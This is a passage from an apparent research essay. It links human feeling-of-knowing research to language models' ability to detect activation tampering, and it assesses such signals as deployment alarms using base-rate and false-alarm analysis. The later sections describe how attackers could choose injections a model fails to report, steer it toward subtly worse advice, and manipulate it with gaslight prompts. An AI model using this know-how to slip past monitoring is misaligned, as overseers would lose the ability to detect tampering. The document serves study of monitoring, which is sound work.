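The number of letters predicted recognition about as well as the feeling did, with gammas of 0.58 and 0.55, respectively. The theory implies this result if the feeling mainly reflects how much has come to mind.

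Koriat ran a more specific test by comparing trials with the same number of correct letters but different numbers of wrong ones. The feeling of knowing was stronger with more wrong letters in 19 of 20 comparisons, while recognition was worse in 15 of 19. Twice, someone reported four wrong letters, with an average rating of 90. Both times, the person had clearly remembered the string from the previous trial, with every letter in the right order.

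A simple version of the theory shows how such a feeling can still be useful. Let C be the number of correct pieces of information that come to mind and W the number of wrong ones. If the feeling F depends only on their total,

F = a + b(C + W)

cov(F, R) = b · [cov(C, R) + cov(W, R)]

where R is 1 if the person recognises the answer and 0 if not, a and b are constants with b positive, and cov is covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. Correct information goes with better recognition, so the first term in the brackets is positive. Wrong information goes with worse recognition, so the second is negative. The feeling predicts success as long as the first term outweighs the second.

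It usually does, because people who have learned something are more likely to recall correct fragments of it than wrong ones. In the experiment, 88.8% of the reported letters were correct. This probably overstates the accuracy of everything that came to mind, because the students had good reason to leave out letters they doubted. They earned a point for each correct letter, but nothing for a trial with any wrong letter.

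Koriat found that correct information tends to come to mind more easily than wrong information, and that this ease also strengthens the feeling of knowing. Under the theory, correct fragments can therefore strengthen the feeling more than wrong ones do, so people can have some sense of whether a fragment is right without direct access to the stored answer.

### When a strong feeling predicts a wrong answer

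If the feeling depends on how much comes to mind, it should fail on questions that mostly bring wrong answers to mind. Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, gave 95 general-knowledge questions to 36 students and calculated two scores for each question:

accessibility = students who gave any answer / all students

accuracy of answers = students who gave the right answer / students who gave any answer

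Of the 36 students, 14 answered the question "Who was the first Roman emperor?", but none said Augustus, so its accessibility was 39% and its accuracy was zero. Koriat calls questions with mostly wrong answers deceptive. Only six students gave an original family name for Bob Dylan, but all six correctly said Zimmerman, so that question had an accessibility of 17% and an accuracy of 100%.

A second experiment tested quick feelings of knowing in 30 other students. After hearing each question, they had five seconds to rate, from 50% to 100%, their chances of choosing the right answer from two options. Koriat told them not to search deliberately for the answer and excluded the few trials on which an answer came to mind anyway. For each question in the first two groups, the wrong option was the most common wrong answer from the first experiment.

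| Type of question | Average feeling of knowing | Correct recognition | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers mostly right | 76.1% | 73.3% | +0.31 |
| Answers mostly wrong (deceptive) | 76.4% | 43.9% | −0.18 |
| Few answers of any kind | 58.7% | 45.1% | +0.02 |

Koriat had matched the first two groups on accessibility, and they produced almost identical feelings of knowing even though recognition differed by 29 percentage points. The deceptive questions and those that drew few answers had similar recognition but very different feelings of knowing. In both comparisons, the feeling varied with how much came to mind rather than with what the students knew.

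Gamma can become negative when a student answers deceptive questions. For example, one question asks who the first Roman emperor was, and the student remembers a lot about Julius Caesar, such as the Rubicon and the Ides of March. The student gives a rating of 90%, then picks Caesar over Augustus. Another question asks which US state Yale University is in, and nothing comes to mind. The student gives a rating of 50% and guesses, with an even chance of being right. If the guess is right, the question with the lower rating is the one answered correctly, so the pair counts as a disagreement. If the guess is wrong, both answers are wrong and the pair doesn't count. Across many such questions, disagreements outnumber agreements, which makes gamma negative.

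The negative correlation is modest: a gamma of −0.18 means that 59% of the relevant pairs disagree. It also didn't appear in every experiment. In the first, students took as long as they liked and chose from four options, and gamma for the deceptive questions was −0.05, not reliably different from zero. Koriat suggests that a few students had strong feelings for good reasons, as someone who had lived in Canberra would when asked about Australia's capital. The students were still badly overconfident. On deceptive questions where their feelings were above their own median, they gave an average rating of 94.3% but recognised only 30.5% of the answers.

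The theory assumes that questions many people answer also bring more fragments to mind in those who can't answer. Koriat tested this by giving 18 more students 30 seconds per question to write down any letters, syllable counts, similar-sounding words or other clues. When they couldn't recall an answer, the students wrote down about 0.38 clues per question for both deceptive and ordinary questions, but only 0.17 for questions that drew few answers. The clues were more often correct for the ordinary questions, though few students reported enough of them for a detailed comparison.

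### What each theory has trouble explaining

The speed of the feeling is a strong argument for cue familiarity. In Reder's experiments, people took less time to judge whether they could answer a question than to retrieve the answer. Supporters of the theory infer that the feeling comes before the search and helps people decide whether to search. They also point to Schwartz and Metcalfe's finding that better-learned targets didn't produce stronger feelings. Koriat replies that this finding counts against a theory in which people detect parts of the correct answer, but not against accessibility, in which wrong information also contributes to the feeling.

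Cue familiarity can't easily explain the results of Koriat's letter experiment. Every trial used the same cue, an on-screen instruction to recall the target, yet people's feelings varied widely with the number of letters they reported. Koriat also argues that the five-second ratings suggest even a quick feeling reflects information the question has brought to mind, because the answers other students had given in the first experiment predicted both how strong these feelings were and whether they were accurate. But familiar questions also tend to bring more to mind, so this result doesn't rule out a contribution from familiarity.

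The same overlap weakens some of the evidence for familiarity. In one experiment by Metcalfe and colleagues, making the cues more familiar also led people to give more answers, both right and wrong. In a 1985 study by Brown and Bradley, people felt more confident of recognising a US state capital after seeing the names of other cities in that state. Those names could have made the state more familiar or supplied possible answers. To separate the theories, an experiment has to vary familiarity and accessibility independently.

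### Familiarity first, then what comes to mind

Koriat and Levy-Sadot propose that each theory is right about a different stage. A familiar question quickly produces an initial feeling, which encourages people to search their memory. What they find can then strengthen the feeling. If the question is unfamiliar, they hardly search, so the number of possible answers they could have found matters much less.

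They illustrate this with two questions they asked Israeli students. When they asked which state Yale is in, nobody gave the right answer, but 42% gave a wrong one, naming nine different states between them. The students who gave no answer expected to recognise the right one 45% of the time but did so only 8% of the time. When they asked another group about the College of William and Mary, nobody gave any answer, and the students correctly felt that they didn't know. Both questions had the same possible answers, but apparently only Yale's familiar name prompted the students to consider them.

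For the main experiment, Koriat and Levy-Sadot wrote 18 sets of four questions. One set asked for the composer and the choreographer of two ballets, the familiar *Swan Lake* and the unfamiliar *The Legend of Joseph*. People can name more composers than choreographers, so the composer questions have more potential answers. In preliminary tests, students rated the familiar subjects 9.0 out of 10 for familiarity on average, and the unfamiliar ones 2.8. Other students listed about seven members of the larger categories in 40 seconds, but only two of the smaller ones.

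Forty students tried to answer the questions and then rated their chances of recognising the right answer among four options. The averages below are calculated from the statistics Koriat and Levy-Sadot report.

| | Few possible answers | Many possible answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar subject | 43 | 55 | 12 |
| Unfamiliar subject | 32 | 34 | 2 |

Familiarity strengthened the feeling in both columns, but the number of possible answers mattered mainly when the subject was familiar. Having more possible answers raised people's confidence, even though it should, if anything, make the right one harder to pick. The feelings also had little to do with knowledge, because the students recognized the correct answer 27.6% of the time on average, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The pattern remained in the eight sets of questions for which nobody recalled a correct answer,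 so the students can't have been detecting answers they were close to recalling.

The evidence about timing is weaker. In a second experiment, 60 students said whether they expected to choose the right answer from two options. Half responded as soon as they had read the question, after an average of 2.2 seconds, and the other half waited ten seconds. According to the theory, the immediate responses should have depended mainly on familiarity. Familiarity had the larger effect, with 60.3% "yes" responses for familiar subjects and 21.9% for unfamiliar ones. But having more possible answers also raised immediate "yes" responses, from 34.6% to 47.6%. The number of possible answers still had an effect when another 20 students responded faster, in 1.7 seconds on average.

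After the ten-second wait, the number of possible answers mattered more for familiar subjects, as in the first experiment, but the immediate responses didn't clearly show this pattern. The difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that familiarity takes time to enable a search. Response times give some support for separate processes, since familiar subjects made "yes" responses faster, whereas larger categories tended to slow both "yes" and "no" responses.

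Koriat and Levy-Sadot therefore revised the theory to distinguish between associations that a question activates automatically and candidates that people find by searching. The automatic associations could affect the feeling almost immediately, even for an unfamiliar subject, while a search takes longer and depends on familiarity. The revision fits the results, but they proposed it after seeing the results. They also mention a 1997 study of tip-of-the-tongue states by Schwartz and Smith that found the reverse pattern, with accessibility mattering only when familiarity was low. They couldn't explain the difference.

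### An inference that feels like direct knowledge

Both theories treat the feeling of knowing as an inference from cues. Koriat (2000), in *The Feeling of Knowing*, argues that people make this inference automatically and are aware only of the feeling it produces. This would explain why the feeling seems like direct contact with a memory, and why people don't correct for a misleading cue, such as having recently seen the same numbers in a different arithmetic problem.

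The accuracy of the feeling depends on how well the cues track what the person knows. Familiarity is usually a useful cue because people tend to know more about subjects they encounter often, but it misleads them when they have seen the question before without learning the answer. The amount of information that comes to mind is useful when most of it is correct, but misleading when most of it comes from a well-known wrong answer. A person's feelings can therefore be reliable for one set of questions and unreliable for another without the person noticing any difference.

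## Do the human theories predict when a model's signal fails?

It helps to check whether models show anything like cue familiarity or accessibility when they judge what they know before applying these ideas to tampering, because an experimenter can compare those judgments with the models' answers.

### Words that models recognise but can't produce

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, looked for something like a tip-of-the-tongue state in language models. They gave six open-weight models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, 1,503 English and 903 Chinese definitions and asked for the words. In 21 attempts at each word, the models never produced 15–29% of the English words and 57–72% of the Chinese ones. They then asked the models to pick each missing word from four options, shown in four different orders. Excluding borderline cases, the models recognised about eleven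 English words, and about five Chinese words, for every one they didn't.

A model can pass this test without having the word stored, by working out which option best fits the definition. When the researchers replaced the right word with another that fitted fairly well, models consistently chose the replacement 28–41% of the time. In the main test, they therefore gave the model the first letter of the missing word (or the first character in Chinese) instead of options, and asked for the word again.

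| Second round of attempts | English words produced | Chinese words produced |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The correct hint added 50 percentage points in English and 30 in Chinese. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times when given a definition of "unilateralism". It gave the right answer in all 20 new samples when told that the word began with "u", and in none without the letter.

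The experiment doesn't show whether the model retrieved a stored word or searched its vocabulary for one that fitted both the definition and the letter. Either way, a model that fails to produce a word often has most of what it needs to do so, which makes its failures a good place to look for a feeling of knowing.

### Asking the model and measuring it

Before each model tried to name a word, Xia and colleagues asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it could pick the word out of four options. They also asked this as a yes-or-no question and recorded the probability of "Yes". The table compares both measures with other signals by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

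| Signal | When it is available | Telling failures from successes (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Written rating | Before the attempt | 0.50–0.59 |
| Probability of "Yes" | Before the attempt | 0.52–0.70 |
| Classifier on the model's activations | Before the attempt | 0.58–0.72 |
| Probability the model gives to its own answer being correct | After one answer | 0.72–0.84 |
| How much 20 sampled answers vary | After 20 answers | 0.73–0.81 |

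The written rating was close to useless, even when the prompt told the model to use the full scale. The probability of "Yes" was more informative, although it came from nearly the same question. With injected thoughts, the probabilities can also reveal something that the written reply doesn't.

Reports made after a failure were no better. The models could give the word, say that it was on the tip of their tongue, or say that they didn't know it. If a tip-of-the-tongue report meant the same thing for models as for people, the models should have made it more often for words they could recognise. But when the researchers asked just after telling a model that its answer was wrong, the odds of such a report were only 1.06 times as high for recognised words as for unrecognised ones. The uncertainty range was 0.75 to 1.50, so a modest difference is still possible.

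How often a model reported a tip-of-the-tongue state depended mostly on its family and on when it was asked. Gemma 3 27B claimed to have 4 of the English words on the tip of its tongue, and Mistral 7B claimed 1,468. Llama 3.1 70B claimed only 10 when asked in a fresh conversation. When asked after its answer had proved wrong, it made the claim for 78% of the words it had failed to produce but could recognise. Asking at that point greatly lowered the model's threshold for making the claim, but didn't make the claim more informative.

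None of the measured signals reliably separated the two kinds of failure either. They can predict that the model is about to get a word wrong, but not whether it could recognise the right one. They may also reveal little about the individual model. The average failure rate of the other five models on the same word predicted a model's failures with an AUROC of 0.86–0.93, much better than the classifier that used the model's own activations. The classifier was probably detecting mostly how hard the word is for any model. An alarm could likewise reflect how strange a text is to any reader instead of a change in this particular model.

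### A familiar name can switch off "I don't know"

There is better evidence for cue familiarity inside the models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which, like transcoders, split a model's computation into features. They looked for features that distinguish people and things the model knows about from those it doesn't. They counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong.

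In the middle layers of the Gemma 2 models, they found features that respond almost only to known names and others that respond almost only to unknown ones, across all four categories. One feature is active for the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another for the made-up title "Turquoise Submarine". Misspelling a famous name, as in "Michael Joordan", is enough to make the model treat it as unknown.

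These features affect what the model says. The researchers asked Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model almost always decline to answer for lack of information, and removing that feature's direction from the weights made it decline much less often. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. The researchers found weaker effects in the two larger models they tested.

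Ferrando and colleagues found the features in Gemma before post-training, but the same features controlled refusals in the post-trained version. Post-training seems to have connected an existing familiarity signal to a new behavior, admitting ignorance.

Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar circuit. Features that support "I can't answer" are active by default in its conversations, and features for known names suppress them. The model declines to say which sport the unknown Michael Batkin plays, but names an apparently random one if an experimenter strengthens the known-name features. This error also occurs without interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. Several of the known-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline.

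This is close to the mistake that familiar questions cause in people. The model can find Karpathy's name familiar without being able to recall a paper by him. The circuit is only part of the explanation, because the experimenters had to change the features by large amounts to get clear effects, and strengthening the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline to name Michael Jordan's sport.

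The circuit, in which a familiar name suppresses "I can't answer", resembles the one that *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes in Gemma 3 27B. There, when a disturbance occurs, evidence carriers suppress gates that support a default "No, I don't detect anything". It isn't known whether the two circuits share any parts.

### Can training remove the reliance on familiarity?

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) treat familiarity as something to rule out. They asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, asked whether the models knew the answers. They scored the responses with a version of d′ that counts a "yes" as a hit if the model answers the question correctly and as a false alarm if it gets the question wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95, GPT 5.2 scored 0.94 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.68. Five small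 open models scored between 0.04 and 0.64, and training raised all of them to about 0.9 or 1.0.

The training tests many slightly altered copies of a model and moves the model's weights towards those of the copies that earn more reward. A copy earns one point for a correct answer and one for judging correctly whether it knows the answer, so a model gains nothing by deliberately answering wrongly and claiming ignorance.

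To test whether the improved judgments still depended on familiarity, the researchers first taught Qwen2.5 1.5B facts about fictional events. They then trained its judgments on ordinary trivia and tested them on questions about the fictional events, where d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65. They conclude that the model was using its own knowledge, since it couldn't have seen the events before the experiment. But the model had been taught the facts for only half of the questions. Those questions would be both more familiar and more likely to get a correct answer, so familiarity could still explain much of the improvement.

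### Confidence that follows consistency

The accessibility theory instead predicts that confidence in one's knowledge should be high whenever something comes readily to mind, right or wrong. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, found an error of this kind. They trained ten models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, their probability of choosing correctly. On topics left out of the training, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy averaged 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the untrained models' written estimates.

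On questions about science and medicine, however, the predictions followed consistency more closely than accuracy:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the M options, which measures how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. Suppose a model gives 97% to one wrong answer and 1% to each of the other three. Its consistency is 0.88, but its accuracy is only 1%.

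For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, confidence correlated 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Confidence was far too high on questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong answer. These correspond to the questions Koriat called deceptive. On arithmetic, where the test questions were close to the training ones, confidence correlated 0.99 with accuracy. Yax and colleagues also found that models learned to track consistency early in training and could do so on new subjects, but learned to track accuracy later and could do so only near the training material.

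Consistency isn't quite the same as accessibility. Koriat and Levy-Sadot's question about which state Yale is in produced unjustified feelings of knowing, although the students gave nine different wrong states. A model that spread its probability evenly over nine wrong states would have low consistency, and its confidence should also be low. People and models share a narrower weakness, which is that both can be confident because one wrong answer comes easily.

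Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of having more information available. They had Qwen2.5-7B write out solutions to mathematics problems. They then gave it longer and longer portions of each solution, and asked each time whether it could solve the problem correctly. Their score was

J = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

With more of the solution available, J moved towards 1 on problems where the model's final output was "yes" and towards 0 where it was "no". More information therefore made the judgment firmer in both directions, whereas a simple accessibility theory predicts only a stronger feeling of knowing. The researchers checked J against that final output, not against whether the solution was right, so the firmer judgments weren't necessarily more accurate.

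### A judgment that doesn't keep up with training

Fu and colleagues also finetuned seven models on new facts. All seven then answered more questions correctly, but in six of them J became a worse guide to which answers were correct. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 39% to 51%, while the AUROC of its J fell from 0.739 to 0.519, almost chance. Some models reported not knowing things they had just learned, while the larger Qwen models tended to report knowledge they didn't have. Further training on the judgment itself corrected the problem and preserved most of the new knowledge.

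An alarm could become outdated in the same way. If a developer measures a model's hit and false-alarm rates and then updates the weights, those rates may no longer apply, even if the update had nothing to do with detecting tampering.

### What the theories predict for an alarm

The predictions below are inferences, because psychologists developed both theories for human memory and they have to be adapted somewhat to apply to tampering. For example, a familiar question strengthens people's feeling of knowing, but an alarm would have to get stronger with unfamiliarity.

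If the alarm depends on cue familiarity, it should go off for odd but harmless inputs, such as a surrealist poem or a badly scanned invoice. It should also miss tampering that looks ordinary. For example, it might miss a vector for friendliness that an attacker adds during a customer-service conversation, where friendly language is normal.

If the alarm depends on accessibility, its strength should reflect how much the disturbance evokes in the model, not how dangerous it is. An injected "birthday" vector could bring up cakes, candles, presents and ages, and set off a strong alarm while doing no harm. A vector that made the model slightly less cautious might evoke almost nothing. Wrong associations should strengthen the alarm as much as right ones, so the alarm needn't be weaker when the model misidentifies the disturbance.

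Koriat and Levy-Sadot propose that the two processes act in sequence in people. If they do so in a model too, detection should come before content. A stronger prediction is that content matters only after detection, since people who find a question unfamiliar hardly search for an answer.

Under all of these accounts, the alarm is accurate only where its cue goes together with real tampering. Let K be the cue, such as how odd the input looks, and let T be 1 if there was tampering and 0 if not. If the strength of the alarm is A = a + bK, with b positive, then

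cov(A, T) = b · cov(K, T)

In a typical injection experiment, the disturbed trials contain something odd and the undisturbed ones don't, so the covariance is positive. In use it could be negative. Suppose only 10% of tampering looks odd, because attackers take care, while 20% of harmless conversations do. An alarm that detected oddness perfectly would have a hit rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Each alarm would be evidence against tampering, just as students' stronger feelings went with worse recognition on Koriat's deceptive questions.

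### How the predictions hold up

| Prediction | Evidence for | Evidence against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd but harmless text sets off the alarm | Gemma 3 27B gave false alarms when the conversation was between Alice and Bob | An out-of-place "Bread." in the model's turn caused none | Supported for some prompts |
| Tampering that looks ordinary goes unreported | Models missed most paraphrased reasoning steps, and prefills in their own style were harder to detect | A visible word that matched the injection usually made it easier to detect | Supported for edited text, unclear for activations |
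| The alarm follows how much the disturbance evokes | Models report concepts far more often than random directions | Some models can locate noise and dropout, which contain no concept | Partly supported |
| The alarm doesn't follow danger | None | None | Untested |
| Detection comes before content | Models say "yes" before they name anything | None | Supported |
| Content matters only after detection | Without the gate heads' signal, models often don't report a position | Models can hold information about a concept they haven't detected | Contradicted for naming |

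The gaslight prompts in *Can LLMs Introspect?* give the first prediction more support, because they led Llama 3.1 70B to report injections that hadn't happened. Those prompts were strange, but they were also attempts to manipulate the model, so they don't test harmless text. They also repeat the claim that the model can't stop thinking about something. A stray "Bread." contains no such claim, and Lederman and Mahowald found that it caused no false alarms. The reports may therefore depend more on whether a text resembles talk of intrusive thoughts than on whether it is unusual. A control by Zou and colleagues also suggests that a visible word can't substitute for an injection. When they wrote the concept words into the text instead of injecting them, the models rarely located them.

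According to the second prediction, if the alarm responds to a mismatch between the activations and the text, an injection of "bread" should be less noticeable just after the word "Bread." In Qwen3-235B, the word instead made the injection easier to detect at most layers. The clear exception was layer 85, where the already low hit rate fell from 3.6% to 1.6%. But this isn't a fair test of ordinary-looking tampering, because "Bread." was itself a bizarre reply to the researcher's explanation. A better experiment would inject "bread" into one conversation about baking and another about tax law, and compare the hit rates. The closest result so far supports the prediction. When Lindsey added a matching vector to the activations before a prefilled word, Opus 4.1 became more willing to accept the word as its own.

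The wiring in Gemma 3 27B may fit the accessibility theory, because its gates respond to the total suppression from many carriers, much as the feeling in Koriat's theory depends on the total amount that comes to mind. However, either adding or subtracting a concept vector weakens the top gate. Subtracting "garlic" shouldn't evoke more garlic, although it might evoke something else. A simpler reading is that the gates respond to how far the activations are from normal. Deciding between these readings would require measuring how much each concept evokes and checking whether that predicts its detection rate better than distance from normal does.

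The experiments also provide little evidence about danger, because most of them inject everyday nouns. The concepts that models detect best, such as "garlic" for Gemma and "justice" for Opus 4.1, have no obvious connection to threat.

The prediction that detection comes before content has the firmest support, though some of that support comes from replies to a question that asks about detection first. Zou and colleagues avoid this problem because their models answer with a single label, either a position or "none". At the end of the prompt, activations in the middle layers begin to show whether the model will report any position. Information about which position appears abruptly at a later layer, such as layer 17 of Llama 3.1 8B or layer 24 of Qwen3-4B. This is the order the theory predicts, although the models identify a position rather than a concept.

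The stronger version fails for concepts. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, restoring the gates removed most reports of an injection but lowered the model's accuracy when forced to name the concept by only about a fifth. A steering vector keeps pushing its word towards the output whether or not the model has detected anything, whereas a person who doesn't think an answer is there stops looking for it.

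### Where the comparison breaks down

The human feeling of knowing concerns a memory that is either present or absent, and a recognition test can show which. Tampering leaves no stored answer for the model to recognise later. The model has to detect a departure from its normal activations, and Lindsey points out that these depend on the prompt. It therefore needs an expectation for the particular text it is processing rather than a fixed standard. That expectation can be wrong, and anyone who alters the weights may alter it too.

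Familiarity is also a useful cue for people because someone who often reads about a subject usually learns about it. A model's training would not have linked its cue to tampering in the same way. Models never encountered concept injection during training, and Lindsey infers that whatever detects it must have developed for some other purpose. So although the human feeling of knowing is usually right, that is no reason to expect the same of the alarm.

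Deceptive questions are also a minority in ordinary life. Koriat had to pick them out, and the question about the first Roman emperor wasn't designed to fool anyone. But an attacker can try many disturbances and keep the ones the model fails to report. Even if the model misses only a few kinds, those would then be the ones it usually faces.

The last difference affects how to test the theories. When a student gives a low rating, the most likely reason is that the feeling was weak. A model that answers "no" may have a strong signal and a trained habit of denial, as the effect of removing Gemma's refusal direction suggests. The habit varies between models. On a different question, one model reported 4 tip-of-the-tongue states and another reported 1,468. So a missed injection doesn't count against either theory until someone checks the activations, or at least the probability of "yes", to see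 whether the signal was weak or the model just didn't report it.

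## How well would the signal work as an alarm in use?

Most injection experiments disturb half or more of their trials. In deployment, nearly every conversation would be undisturbed, so an alarm's value would depend mainly on how rarely it goes off by mistake.

### A million conversations

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* measured a hit rate of 63.8% and a false-alarm rate of 7.3% in Gemma 3 27B without its refusal direction. Suppose an alarm with those rates monitors a million conversations, and someone has tampered with 100 of them, or 1 in 10,000 (the real share is unknown). It would go off in about 64 of the tampered conversations and about 73,000 of the others, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be real.

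In general,

share of alarms that are true = πh / [πh + (1 − π)f]

where π is the share of conversations with tampering, h is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Half of the alarms are true when the two terms in the denominator are equal:

f = πh / (1 − π) ≈ 0.0001 × 0.638 ≈ 0.000064

That is about 6 false alarms per 100,000 clean conversations, more than a thousand times fewer than Gemma gave.

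An operator could reach that rate by raising the response threshold, but would lose most of the hits. The table shows estimates of how many would remain, assuming that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width. The estimates are rough because real data often depart from bell curves at the extremes.

| d′ | AUROC | Hit rate at 6.4 false alarms per 100,000 | True and false alarms in a million conversations |
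|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 (Gemma without its refusal direction) | 0.90 | 2% | 2 and 64 |
| 2.9 | 0.98 | 18% | 18 and 64 |
| 4.2 | 0.998 | 64% | 64 and 64 |

An AUROC of 0.98 would look excellent in most research papers, yet fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be real.

Gemma's figures overstate how well the alarm would work in use, because the prompt told the model to expect injections and the researchers chose a layer where injections worked well. The model detects far more injections with its refusal direction removed, but an operator couldn't offer that version to the public because it would comply with harmful requests.

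The alarm would do much better where tampering is already likely. Each alarm multiplies the estimated odds of tampering by h/f, which is about 8.7 here. If an intruder had altered one in ten conversations on a server, about half of the alarms there would be true.

### What a clean record can show

Some studies report no false alarms at all, but from small samples. If the true false-alarm rate is f, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

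f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Clean trials without a false alarm | Upper limit on the false-alarm rate | False alarms this allows in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 125 | 2.4% | 24,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 47,000 | 0.0064% | 64 |

The first two rows match Lederman and Mahowald's control samples for Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen's false-alarm rate could therefore be higher than the 7.3% in the example.

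Rivera and Africa planned 125 clean trials for testing their trained detectors. That is too few to tell whether the best detector, which caught 95.5% of injections, has a true false-alarm rate of zero or 2.4%. If the rate is zero, every alarm is real, but if it is 2.4%, only about 1 alarm in 250 is real when tampering is as rare as in the example.

Studies with larger samples have already found errors. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues reported three false alarms in 972 control trials, about 50 times the rate needed.

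The trials also have to resemble real use. Thousands of repeats of trials 1 to 10 would never have revealed that "Trial 30" makes Gemma report apples. An operator would need about 47,000 varied conversations, including long, badly written and very strange ones, all known to be free of tampering. A company could probably collect these by replaying conversations on a secure machine.

### Does the alarm go off unasked?

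Models are worse at detecting injected concepts when nobody explains concept injection to them first, and in ordinary use nobody asks them about it. To work as an alarm, the signal would have to appear without being asked for, while the model is doing something else.

The closest example to such an alarm in use is a model that interrupts its own answer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards unrelated topics at every token. When they steered Llama 3.3 70B towards body positions, it began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a better explanation, though it still brought in a law of optics. A separate model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second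 75.

Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of steered replies and improved its answer in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved theirs in less than 1%. None of the 7,892 replies without steering contained a restart, which puts the upper limit on the false alarm rate at about 0.04%. In the example of a million conversations, an alarm based on restarts would catch about 7 of the 100 cases of tampering and raise between 0 and about 380 false alarms.

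These restarts probably don't come from sensing the injected vector. McKenzie and colleagues gave the same model, without steering, the off-topic openings of steered replies as if it had written them. The unsteered model restarted 7–13.5% of the time, compared with 2–3% for the steered model in a matched test. The text alone was enough to trigger a restart, and steering seemed to make one less likely. A separate program reading the replies could detect the same change of subject.

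Most real tampering would also be less obvious than the tampering tested. The researchers left out abstract directions and directions related to the question, both of which have effects that are harder to recognise as off topic. Someone who steered a model towards slightly worse advice on the right subject might never cause a restart. Reasoning models also often correct themselves in ordinary use, so the same phrases would cause many false alarms.

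Something besides the text of a correction may help the model stay on topic afterwards. McKenzie and colleagues kept the steering active and compared the text that followed a correction with what the model wrote after an on-topic opening of the same length. The text after the correction scored 54.5 for relevance, compared with 30.4 after the on-topic opening and 8.7 with no opening. The words of the correction may give the model better guidance, or the model may be resisting the steering in some other way. In either case, the operator gets no warning beyond the restart.

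Telling Llama 3.3 70B to stop if it noticed itself going off topic raised its restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%. The share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same. The instruction may just make the model more willing to write phrases that signal a restart, so an operator would need to measure false alarms again before using the instruction.

### Asking after every reply

An operator can also question the model automatically, as Anthropic already does to look for misuse. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, asking it to assess the conversation's safety. The answer gives the kind of harm, a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to write a few more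 tokens.

On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with the other classifier, which may also be wrong. But the method has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed.

Asking about tampering would be harder than asking about misuse, because evidence of misuse is usually in the text, where the model can reread it, while an injected vector adds no text. The tampering may also affect the answer, especially if it continues while the model replies. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would mean 10,000 false alarms in a million conversations. The priority score could help reviewers start with the strongest cases. But a model's written confidence ratings are often unreliable, so it might be better to rank conversations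 by the probability the model assigns to "yes".

### Reading the activations instead

Measured signals often reveal more than a model's answers do, as in the tests of tip-of-the-tongue states and of the rise in surprisal after edits. An activation probe is a small classifier that scores a model's activations for some property, such as deception. One simple kind scores a new case by its position along the direction from one average activation to another. Heidari and colleagues used this method to measure how test-like a prompt was.

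According to the monthly review *AI Safety at the Frontier*, probes are cheap because they use activations the model has already computed, while monitoring with a second language model as capable as the first could double the cost of running the service. The review reports that combining the two can greatly reduce cost and also reduce errors.

Choosing a threshold for a probe is hard. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) tested several kinds of probe on Llama 3.1 8B. They report AUROC because it depends only on how a probe ranks cases, so it requires no threshold. No single threshold works across different kinds of probe, or for both familiar and new data. An operator therefore has to set the threshold on clean conversations from the actual service, based on the false-alarm rate it can tolerate, and recheck it when users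 or models change.

AI companies already use such measurements. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal monitoring system whose first layer is activation probes. The later layers are a model that reviews cases, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, after which people respond.

Anthropic's interpretability team has also made monitoring a priority. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal less. Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools for translating activations into text. But the team says these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

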